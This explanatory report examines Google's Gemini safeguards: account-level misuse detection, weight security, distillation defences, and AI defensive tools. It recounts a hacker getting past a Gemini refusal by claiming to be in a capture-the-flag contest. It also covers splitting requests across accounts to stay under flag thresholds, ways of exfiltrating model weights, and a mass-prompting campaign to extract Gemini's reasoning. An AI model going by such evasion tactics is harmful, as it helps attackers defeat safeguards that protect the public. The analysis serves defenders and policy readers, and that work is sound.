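Most Gemini users never apply for anything, so Google has to judge them by how they behave. Google (2026) describes using automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse of its consumer AI products after launch, drawing on usage logs, social media and tips from trusted partners. Reviewers can find signs of misuse in an account's history that they would miss in a single conversation. For example, if a small business suddenly sends fifty times its usual number of requests, somebody may have stolen its password. If the account also changed hands the week before, theft or resale becomes more likely.

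Counting suspicious requests per account also makes rare attackers much easier to find. Suppose 100 of ten million accounts belong to attackers. Each attacker sends ten harmful requests, and a detector flags half of them. Each honest user sends 100 requests, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The table shows how many accounts Google would have to review under two rules, assuming the detector's errors are independent.

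| Rule | Attackers found, out of 100 | Honest accounts under review |
|---|---|---|
| Review after one flag | 99.9 | 950,000 |
| Review after three flags | 95 | 1,500 |

Waiting for three flags misses about five attackers and cuts the number of innocent people under review by a factor of more than 600. A team of human reviewers could review 1,500 accounts.

However, the errors are not independent. An honest penetration tester asks about exploits every day, and the detector will wrongly flag the questions each time. Many accounts with three flags would therefore belong to security researchers and biologists. The best argument for combining account checks with vetting is that Google could approve these people once and stop treating their work as suspicious.

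Attackers can also adapt by using several accounts. If one attacker sent ten harmful requests from five accounts, two from each, no account would reach three flags. Google therefore has to look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, the same device or nearly identical prompts. If it could link all five, it could count their flags together.

### A wrongful suspension

On 28 November 2026, a developer posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. Google told him that the account appeared to have been created or used along with several others to violate its policies, possibly by a bot, and that it would consider deleting the account from October 2027. He had been trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, a Google app in which AI agents write software. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos because of a Gemini subscription.

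They were wrong about the cause. Copes (2026) reports in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* that the developer had left the account unused for a while and then activated a free trial, and that this combination set off Google's fraud detection. Google restored the account within a day, called the suspension a mistake and said it had nothing to do with AI. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google compared its automated checks to a bank's fraud monitoring and admitted that they occasionally produce false positives.

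This case shows how easily a link between accounts, or the appearance of one, can mislead, though it wasn't a failure of Google's defences against AI misuse. It also shows how much harm an error can do when the same company provides a person's AI model and email. The developer had a post with millions of views and a reply from someone at Google DeepMind, but most people in his position would have only an appeal form, as Sharma points out.

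Google responded that when someone misuses Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service, not the rest of their Google account. On 1 December, it wrote this limit into Antigravity's terms, added a way to appeal and kept its ban on sharing or pooling accounts, according to Copes. It also expanded text-message verification so that more people could unlock their own accounts.

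This is much fairer to honest users, and Google needs them to trust the checks. But it is a weaker deterrent. An attacker who gets a warning learns that Google has noticed, and one who loses access only to Gemini can return with a new account. The word "standard" leaves Google room to act faster in a serious case, as it would need to if someone asked for help with a pathogen.

A suspension hinders an attacker more when a replacement account costs more. In the earlier example, an attacker needed around 11 accounts to unlock one biological sub-task. At an invented price of $10 each, those accounts would cost about $110. If every account required proof of identity, and a convincing stolen identity cost $1,000, the total would be about $11,000. The cost of passing a text-message check is closer to the lower figure, because the check proves that someone has a phone number but reveals little about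 who they are.

### Hackers who used Gemini

*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a January 2025 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, provides some of the best evidence on how attackers use Gemini. Government-backed groups used the model to research targets, look up known vulnerabilities and fix faulty code. Iranian groups used it the most. Gemini helped the hackers work faster but did not give them new abilities, and they mostly tried simple jailbreaks that were already public.

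By November 2025, the group was describing more inventive attempts. A hacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, got useful help, and kept using the same excuse. Members of an Iranian group posed as students. They also pasted in a script containing their control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt their wider campaign. Google disabled accounts and other assets connected with such activity and used what it learned to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers.

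These cases support vetting quite directly. In an ordinary chat, a user can claim any purpose, and the model cannot check whether it is true. A background check on an organisation would at least have required the hacker to invent a competition team with a history. The Iranian case also shows the value of watching accounts after users gain access, because the hackers revealed far more than they could have learned from a refusal.

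But Google can publish only the cases it catches. Its analysts presumably recognised some of these hackers because they were already tracking them, and a small group with no history would be harder to spot. The reports are therefore good evidence that Google finds some state-backed users, but readers can infer very little from them about what share of attackers it finds.

The threat has also grown since those early reports. In February 2026, the group published an update on attackers' advances in using AI and its work with Google DeepMind to counter them, according to Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma*. By July, it had identified what deSouza described as the first known zero-day exploit built entirely with AI, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Google Cloud sets out AI security plan with Gemini & Wiz*. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know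 about. Eighteen months earlier, the hackers in Google's reports had mainly used AI to save time. Google's account checks won't detect an attacker who builds such an exploit with another company's model.

### Stolen logins and small defenders

A stolen Fairwind login may be worth more to a hacker than a good jailbreak, because the model behind it has no cyber guardrails to defeat. Suppose each of 650 organisations gives access to ten employees, and each employee has a one in 10,000 chance per year of losing control of the account. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is:

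1 − (1 − 0.0001)^6500 ≈ 0.48

Phishing-resistant login lowers the chance that any one account is compromised, because a thief can't get in just by tricking an employee into typing a code on a fake website. It does little against malware on the employee's computer or an employee who sells access. Google would reply that an intruder still has to use the model through Google's servers, where a burst of attacks on unfamiliar targets should stand out from the member's normal work. Google can also end that access at once, which it couldn't do if the weights were stolen. But penetration testing teams routinely attack unfamiliar systems, so an intruder who chose such a team's account and worked slowly might look ordinary.

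The checks also reduce privacy. To notice that a user's behaviour has changed, Google has to keep records of past behaviour, and a collection of identity documents would be a target for thieves. Organisational vetting reduces this problem, since Google can check a hospital without collecting every engineer's passport. A permission check also limits it, because only people who trigger the check have to identify themselves. Neither helps a journalist or a dissident who has a legitimate question and a good reason to stay anonymous.

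Vetting by reputation also favours established organisations. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may not have the security team, track record or Google Cloud contact that a national telecommunications company has. Google's priorities are defensible while access is scarce, because a fix at a large platform can protect millions of people who will never apply. They are harder to defend permanently, since attackers often prefer the targets with the weakest defences.

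Google does offer some help to smaller defenders. Any Google Cloud customer can use its patching agent, CodeMender, with publicly available models, and Google Cloud has released Mantis, a tool for finding and fixing bugs, as open-source software. Flynn also points to $36 million for 35 cyber clinics in the United States, which have given free, hands-on help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities. For a small hospital with no security staff, a clinic's help may well be more useful than access to Fairwind. Capable independent researchers are worse off, because the free tools don't remove the public models' guardrails, which may block them when they try to prove that a flaw is real.

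## Protecting Gemini's weights from theft and copying

Almost every safeguard on Gemini, from its refusals to the account checks, depends on keeping attackers from getting the weights. Google can disable a stolen login, but it cannot monitor or shut down a stolen copy of the model, and the thief can train the copy to stop refusing harmful requests.

A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) explains why thieves would want a model's weights. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that expense and can generate 1,000 tokens for less than half a cent. The loss is also permanent. When RAND published the study, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked, and its developer could not get it back.

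### Limiting who can reach the weights

Shah and colleagues describe three layers of protection: access control, hardened environments and encrypted processing. They would protect everything from the training data to the classifiers, but they expect attackers to target the post-trained weights first. An attacker who stole a classifier could privately test harmful requests against it until one got through, but could not use it to run Gemini.

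Building a large model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. Under the principle of least privilege, the company gives access to software, computing clusters and buildings only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. Employees prove their identity with something such as a physical security key. A dedicated team monitors how each person uses their access, looking for permissions it can withdraw and for signs that an outsider has tricked somebody.

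The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. Practice has sometimes been much looser than either side would like. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops.

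### Hardened environments

The number of people who work with a model matters less if few of them can copy it. An engineer checking how well a new version of Gemini writes code needs its test scores, not its weights. Shah and colleagues therefore want other software to reach the model only through a narrow interface, which might accept a request to run a test but have no command for reading out the weights. The company also logs activity, looks for copies of the weights where they should not be, and tries to detect data leaving the network.

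The size of the weights helps here, because a frontier model takes up terabytes. The time needed to copy it out is:

time = size of the weights ÷ speed of the connection

If outgoing data were limited to one megabyte per second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. That would be a serious obstacle to a thief but would hardly affect a small research team, because the connection could still carry about 250,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each. However, a service sending 50 tokens per second to each of a million customers would need 200 megabytes per second, which is fast enough to steal the weights in under three hours. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, and others said they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

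### How an enclave works

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. An intruder who has taken over the machine can then read them from its memory. A hardware enclave, which is a protected part of a processor, prevents this. It encrypts whatever leaves the chip, including data on its way to memory, and isolates the model from all other software on the machine, even the operating system. Shah and colleagues cite examples from AMD and Intel, as well as Nvidia's H100 graphics processor.

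The owner of the weights still has to know that the machine asking for them contains a real enclave running the right program. Remote attestation provides the proof. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The company encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. The enclave loads the program that will run the model. The processor calculates a fingerprint of that program, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of it.
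3. The processor signs the fingerprint using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the approved program. Only then does it send the key, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

If an intruder changes the program to save a copy of the weights, the program's fingerprint changes and the program doesn't receive the key. A customer can also check the fingerprint before sending a prompt, so an enclave can keep the customer's data private as well.

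Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. An approved program will pass the check even if it has a flaw that lets users read its memory. Attackers may also tamper with the chip or infer secrets from side channels such as its timing or power use. Even so, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology, known as confidential computing, was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

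Enclaves suit deployment better than training. A deployed model's weights stay fixed, and the same program can run for weeks. During training, engineers keep changing the code, and every change produces a new fingerprint that someone must approve. When a run goes wrong, engineers also want to inspect the numbers that the enclave hides. Shah and colleagues add that using enclaves for training would require larger changes to the infrastructure. They also mention cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data without special chips, but those were still too inefficient for large language models.

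A company that uses enclaves only in deployment therefore leaves its training cluster as the easier target. The weights there may be just as valuable to a thief, who doesn't need the final training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

### Five levels, defined by the attacker

RAND drew on interviews with about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each is likely to stop.

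| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Multi-factor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, copy-resistant interfaces |
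| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, output limits built into hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a more capable attacker is more likely to get through any single layer. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a bribed technician, or to an attacker using a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a computer.

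RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the levels above SL3. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep everyone out, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### How Google arrived at Level 2+

In version 1.0 of its framework, from May 2024, Google used its own scale of five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and matched them roughly to RAND's. It did not yet say which level a dangerous model would need. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind*, found the security measures disappointing and pointed out that some people would keep unilateral access to the weights (access without anyone else's approval) at every level below the highest. The criticism was accurate, since even at the second-highest level Google planned to give these people specially hardened workstations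 rather than end their access.

Version 2.0, from February 2025, assigned a RAND security level to each CCL. Google recommended SL2 for the CBRN and cyber thresholds, arguing that the poorly resourced groups who would gain most from a model's help with weapons probably couldn't steal it. But SL2 doesn't cover threats from insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

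Google addressed this in April 2026 with Security Level 2+, which it defined in version 3.1 and recommends for all three misuse CCLs. The level builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include background checks, a team devoted to insider risk, a search of the training data for tampering, and a round-the-clock response to intrusions. Google also now aims to prevent unauthorised changes to the weights as well as theft. Someone who secretly altered Gemini inside Google could weaken the safeguards for every user at once.

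These additions are worthwhile, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the higher standard as one of the update's two main changes. But the attackers Google now considers are much the same as those in RAND's definition of SL3, and the measures Level 2+ omits are mostly the ones that make SL3 expensive. Google says SL3 may add measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. It recommends that level only for models that substantially speed up AI research.

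A background check may catch an employee with a criminal past, but it won't stop a hacker who has taken over an honest employee's computer. Requiring two people to approve any access to the weights helps in both cases, because the thief must also corrupt or deceive a second person.

Google adopts RAND's goals for each security level but not RAND's lists of measures, which RAND offered only as a guide. This is reasonable in a field that changes quickly, but it means that two companies could claim the same level with very different defences. Google says its actual security may often exceed what it recommends, but it does not commit to that.

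### Is it enough for a model like Argon?

Level 2+ is the recommended standard for a model that, like Argon, may have reached the CBRN and cyber CCLs, but it is not meant to stop a state from stealing the weights.

Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it counts on society's defences to limit the damage. For CBRN weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model could not mount a theft on the scale that SL3 attackers could.

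The CBRN argument assumes that the thief is also the eventual user, but they may not be the same. A criminal syndicate could steal the weights and sell them, or a state could steal them and then lose control of its copy. A small group that could never break into Google might then download the stolen weights. Something similar happened in 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware spread using an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, by RAND's count.

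There are some good replies to this objection. A state that stole Gemini would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and the states most able to steal it tend to have skilled hackers and weapons scientists already, so they would gain less from it than a small group would. Google also could not promise to keep those states out. RAND did not think that anyone using standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so requiring SL5 would in effect bar anyone from deploying such a model.

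These replies are much stronger arguments against SL5 than against SL3. A company can require two people to approve access to the weights without rebuilding its data centres, and that would make theft harder for spies as well as criminals. SL3 seems the more sensible minimum for a model that may already have crossed two thresholds.

Level 2+ is aimed at the right attackers, but AI models are making those attackers stronger, which is another reason for caution. In 2024, RAND estimated what each class of attacker could do and warned that this might change substantially. Two years later, Argon completed all 12 of Google's simulated cyberattacks. A criminal group with a comparable model, perhaps from another company, may now be able to attempt attacks that only a state could have managed when RAND drew up its scale.

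### Whether one company's security is worth much alone

Google expects its recommended security levels to have "limited social utility" unless the whole frontier AI field applies them. In version 2.0 of the framework, it warned that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 omits that warning but lets Google match the weaker security of its rivals. It also lets the company set aside the recommended level if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

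A small calculation shows how far the argument holds. Say that three companies have equally dangerous models, and that each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one model gets out is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 27%

If one company cuts its risk to 1%, the total falls to about 20%. If all three do, it falls to 3%. Google is therefore right that most of the benefit comes from acting together. But a company acting alone still removes about a quarter of the risk in this example, as long as thieves do not target its rivals instead. This is also no reason for any company to wait, since one of them has to act first.

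Recommendations alone usually don't get a whole industry to act. In a separate report, RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, and found that such systems need capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. Google's framework contributes to the requirements, but Google can't inspect its competitors to check that they comply.

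Defence against states would probably also need government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that the United States could secure its AI systems at that level if doing so became strategically important. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for data centres. If either effort succeeds, it will be harder to excuse weak security by claiming that nobody can protect weights from a capable state.

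### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues were unsure whether this was a realistic threat. They cited Carlini and colleagues, who had shown that someone with ordinary API access could gradually work out approximate weights or details of a model's architecture. They also mentioned distillation, in which an attacker trains another model to imitate the original without needing its weights.

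To distil Gemini, an attacker writes a large number of prompts on some subject, records the answers, and fine-tunes another model on them. Developers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. The student will not match Gemini in general, but on similar questions it may come fairly close for a small fraction of the cost.

A reasoning model's intermediate steps are more useful than its final answers to someone training another model to copy it. A model trained only on the solution to an equation learns little, but one trained on each step can learn the method. Google therefore usually shows users a summary of Gemini's reasoning instead of the full version.

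Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign to get around this. The attackers sent more than 100,000 prompts instructing Gemini to think in the user's language. GTIG thinks the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, across many kinds of task. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the full reasoning.

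Collecting 100,000 answers would have cost about $1,000, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens. If the prompts were spread over 1,000 accounts, each account would send only 100, which is hard to tell from ordinary use unless Google notices that the prompts resemble one another.

Google found that distillation attempts became more common during 2025 and came from private companies and researchers around the world. It saw no direct attacks on its frontier models that year by the state-backed hackers and propaganda groups it tracks. Its terms of service forbid unauthorised distillation, although Google Cloud offers customers authorised ways to do it. When Google detects an attempt, it can block the activity, take legal action, or use defences that make the student model worse. It does not explain how these defences work, presumably so that copiers cannot avoid them.

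This account comes entirely from Google. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) notes that such self-assessments cast the company as "the victim and the hero", and finds it somewhat loaded to call distillation intellectual property theft. Google also decides by itself who counts as an attacker, though a university team studying how Gemini reasons in Swahili might send many similar prompts for legitimate reasons.

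Most of these copiers seem to want a cheaper product, which is a commercial problem for Google, not a severe harm. But a student model runs on somebody else's machines, without Google's monitoring, so a capable enough one could pose a misuse risk. Shah and colleagues think refusals may limit this danger, because a student cannot learn from answers Gemini declines to give. That seems plausible for biology, where the dangerous details are specific and Gemini can withhold them. It seems less plausible for cyberattacks, since a student could learn much of what a hacker needs from thousands of harmless answers about writing and debugging code.

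## Big Sleep and CodeMender: using AI to strengthen society's defences

Google's safeguards can't stop someone who has stolen Gemini's weights or who uses another company's model. Societal readiness, which means using AI to strengthen likely targets, can still help. Shah and colleagues want severely harmful attacks to require a lot of skill and resources, even with AI's help.

In the earlier invented example, a group's chance of completing a four-step biological attack was about 1.6%, and a model raised it to 8.1% by making one step five times as likely to succeed. A defence that made any other step a fifth as likely to succeed would bring the chance back to 1.6%, even if the group still had the model. For instance, better checks by suppliers might cut the group's chance of obtaining the materials from 90% to 18%.

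The 2025 paper lists examples in three areas:

- **Cyber defence:** helping power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure patch their software, developing hardened software, and reducing false alarms in the systems that detect intruders.
- **Biosecurity:** spotting pandemics early from public data or from genetic material in wastewater, and letting people report infections and track their own risk without giving up their privacy.
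- **Information:** tools against scams, such as watermarks that identify AI-generated content, and tools against misinformation, such as "community notes for the entire internet".

These are only brief suggestions, with no costs or targets. Google has done the most about the first area.

### How Big Sleep finds flaws

Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches software for unknown vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind built it with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Such an agent generally reads a program's code, guesses what input might make it misbehave, and runs the program to check.

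A buffer overflow is a typical target. Suppose a program reserves space for a name of 16 characters but copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. If the user types a 40-character name, the last 24 characters overwrite the memory next to that space. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to make the program run the attacker's own instructions. An agent can notice the missing check in the code and confirm the flaw by entering a long name.

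By November 2024, Big Sleep had found an exploitable buffer overflow in SQLite, a free database engine that many other programs use. The following summer, it found a more urgent SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reports that, according to Google, only attackers knew about this flaw. Google Cloud says that Google combined Big Sleep with information from its threat analysts to identify the flaw just before attackers were going to use it. SQLite's developers fixed it before it affected users, according to iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation*.

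Google believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. But SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* points out that Google refused to explain how, so outsiders can't tell how much the agent contributed. If the analysts already knew that attackers were interested in SQLite, they had narrowed the search to one program. The result was still valuable, because one fix in SQLite can protect users of many other programs once those programs adopt it.

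### How CodeMender writes and checks a patch

In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws. Over six months of development, it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. The Hacker News (2025) quotes researchers Raluca Ada Popa and Four Flynn on the launch. Both also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

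In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that has found tens of thousands of bugs in open-source software since 2016. OSS-Fuzz uses fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs and recording which ones crash it. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, describe how the combined system works:

1. OSS-Fuzz finds an input that crashes the program. False alarms are very rare because the system can repeat the crash.
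2. CodeMender receives the crash details and the source code. It explores several possible causes in parallel, then writes a patch for the one it identifies as the root cause.
3. The system tests the patch in an isolated environment. The program must compile, the crash must be gone, and the program's other functions must still work.
4. During the beta phase, a Google engineer reviews the patch before Google sends it to the maintainers, the people who look after the project.

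Finding the root cause matters because a bad patch can pass the tests. In the buffer overflow example, a patch that rejected names of exactly 40 characters would stop the recorded crash, but a 41-character name would still overwrite memory. According to Particle News, CodeMender also uses a second language model to criticise its changes, and differential testing to compare how the old and new versions behave.

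The combined system currently covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. A hospital program that shows one patient's records to another may never crash, so fuzzing would probably miss the mistake.

Google also uses AI to prevent whole classes of flaws, which is slower than patching a single flaw but can remove flaws that nobody has found yet. CodeMender added automatic length checks to parts of libwebp, an image library, and Google DeepMind says these would have blocked the exploit of a serious 2023 flaw. Gemini 4 Argon's agents are rewriting C and C++ code in Rust, a language designed to avoid memory errors. Zorz reports that this includes more than 800,000 lines for the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, which Google was still auditing and testing in October 2026.

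### Far more flaws found than fixed

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on flaws found by AI. Since April 2026, Project Glasswing has given selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and records some of the results in a public ledger.

By 2 November, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That means maintainers had fixed only about 4% of these reported flaws. The gap was also widening. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger with its state on 8 September:

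| | 8 September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |

The ledger probably makes the situation look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, which leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. VulnCheck itself counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Anthropic also reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Large companies with paid security teams seem to be coping much better than open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

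Some of the reported flaws may not be real. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed a decision.

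So the 4,866 unfixed reports are a better measure of the work AI has given maintainers than of the danger to people, which they measure poorly. Maintainers have to examine even a false report before they can dismiss it.

### Why faster discovery can mean longer exposure

Suppose a project's maintainers can fix 10 flaws a month and receive eight reports. They can fix each new flaw within a few weeks. An AI tool then raises the number of reports to 20 a month, and the backlog grows by 10 a month. If the maintainers work through the reports in order, the wait for a new one is:

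wait in months = backlog ÷ fixes per month

After six months, the backlog is 60, so a flaw reported then will wait another six months for a fix. Researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If the finder does so here, attackers can read about the flaw roughly three months before the maintainers fix it. Without the tool, the maintainers would have fixed it within weeks of the report.

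The tool still helps, because the maintainers now fix 10 flaws a month instead of eight, and some of these might otherwise have stayed hidden for years. But flaws that people would have reported anyway now stay open longer. Flaws that people would not have reported also become more dangerous once somebody publishes them, or if attackers with similar tools find them.

The maintainers could fix the most serious flaws first, so if only two of the 20 monthly reports were serious, those two would never have to wait long. But the maintainers would first have to identify those two, and false reports slow this down. In early figures on Glasswing, serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

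CodeMender addresses this problem by supplying a patch with the report. If checking a finished patch took a third as long as writing one, the maintainers in the example could handle 30 flaws a month, and the backlog of 60 would disappear in six months. However, Google's engineers also have to review every patch during the beta, so the backlog could move to Google. Google could show whether this is happening by publishing how many patches CodeMender has written since July, how many of them maintainers have accepted, and how long each one took.

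Users also have to install the fix. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. A hospital that can't easily switch off its equipment may take longer.

### What a watermark can do against manipulation

SynthID is Google DeepMind's system for adding hidden watermarks to AI-generated images, video, audio and text. According to The Decoder, it watermarks text by slightly changing the probabilities of a model's possible next tokens, but only where this won't make the answer worse.

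A simplified version shows how software can detect such a change. Suppose a secret key marks half of all possible tokens as favoured at each point in the text. Ordinary writing would contain about 50% favoured tokens, while a watermarked model might use 60%. Someone with the key can count them and calculate how unusual the result is:

z = (favoured tokens − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

Here n is the number of tokens, and z is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations. In a text of 200 tokens, 120 favoured ones give a z of 2.8, and ordinary writing would contain at least that many only about 0.3% of the time. In a text of 20 tokens, 12 favoured ones give a z of 0.9, and ordinary writing would contain at least that many about a quarter of the time. The watermark is therefore much easier to detect in an essay than in a short social media post. It also gets weaker if someone rewrites the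 text, because the new words don't follow the key.

Image watermarking has a similar limit. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) says that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, are too small for SynthID to mark. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) adds that the system doesn't solve the problem of AI misinformation.

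A watermark can identify only content from models that add one. This is becoming less of a problem. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, and offers a public tool to check for it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A propagandist can still choose a model that doesn't add a watermark. If people come to expect one on all AI-generated content, they may trust an unmarked fake more.

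SynthID is probably most useful against deception about where something came from. If a scammer imitates a relative's voice with a tool that adds watermarks, software could warn the victim. It would do much less against the kind of manipulation in Google's tests, where a chatbot tried to change people's opinions in conversation. The participants presumably knew they were talking to a chatbot, so they would have learned nothing new from a label. A watermark also doesn't show whether a claim is true.

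### What Google has done for biosecurity

The paper's biosecurity suggestions are mostly about detecting outbreaks early. Wastewater monitoring could do this even for an unknown pathogen. A genetic fragment that appears 3, 6, 12 and 24 times in four weekly samples stands out from one that appears about 1,000 times every week, because a fragment that keeps doubling may come from something spreading from person to person. If infections also double every week, detecting the outbreak four weeks earlier means responding when there are one-sixteenth as many.

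Google does not appear to have announced its own programme for wastewater monitoring or infection reporting. Its main addition is SynthID Bio, a watermark for AI-designed proteins, which Kohli, Stutz and colleagues announced in *SynthID Bio* on 30 September 2026. It is meant to help companies that screen DNA orders for known threats, because AI can design harmful proteins that look unlike any of those threats. Microsoft's researchers showed that thousands of disguised toxic proteins could get past screening software, then helped to develop and deploy an update, according to the company's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

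A protein is a chain of amino acids, and designers can often replace some of them without changing what the protein does. SynthID Bio uses this freedom to hide a pattern, or watermark, in the sequence, and a DNA company with the key can check for it. A second version hides a signature in the predicted positions of the protein's atoms. In laboratory tests on three targets, watermarked proteins bound to their targets as often and as strongly as unmarked ones (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*).

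The company can tell from the watermark that an unfamiliar design came from a model with safeguards, so its staff can spend more time on other orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* calls the watermark a proof of concept and acknowledges that watermarking alone does not prevent misuse.

Outside experts warn that the AI tools that add the watermark can also remove it, according to Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation*. Removal would be a serious problem for tracing a dangerous protein to its source. It matters less for screening, because a design without a watermark gets the usual checks. An attacker would gain more by adding a watermark to a dangerous design, or by getting a trusted model to produce such a design. The watermark therefore depends on the security of the key and on the safeguards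 of every model that uses it.

Google has done little for biosecurity compared with its work on software. SynthID Bio could make one step of an attack harder if DNA companies and other developers adopt it, but it would not help detect or treat a disease already spreading.

### Does AI favour the defender?

Google's *A summer of security* says that the company's new tools can "give the advantage back to security defenders". There are good reasons to expect this in the long run. Defenders can search their own code before they release it, while attackers often have to work without the source code. A single patch can also stop attackers from using a flaw on millions of computers.

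The difficulty is that fixing some of the flaws may not help much. Suppose a system has 40 flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one independently. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.9^40 ≈ 99%

If the defenders fix half of the 40 flaws, the attackers' chance of finding at least one falls only from 99% to 88%. If they fix 38, it falls to 19%. Most of the benefit comes near the end, so defenders could work for years before attackers noticed much difference. The calculation also assumes that the attackers don't improve. If better AI doubled their chance of finding each flaw, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the remaining 20, the same as before the defenders started.

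Attackers are improving. In May 2026, Google's threat analysts reported that North Korean and Chinese state hackers were experimenting with AI to exploit flaws. John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, said there were probably many more AI-assisted exploits than Google had traced, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). But VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that Anthropic was credited with finding. The number of flaws AI finds is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks will follow.

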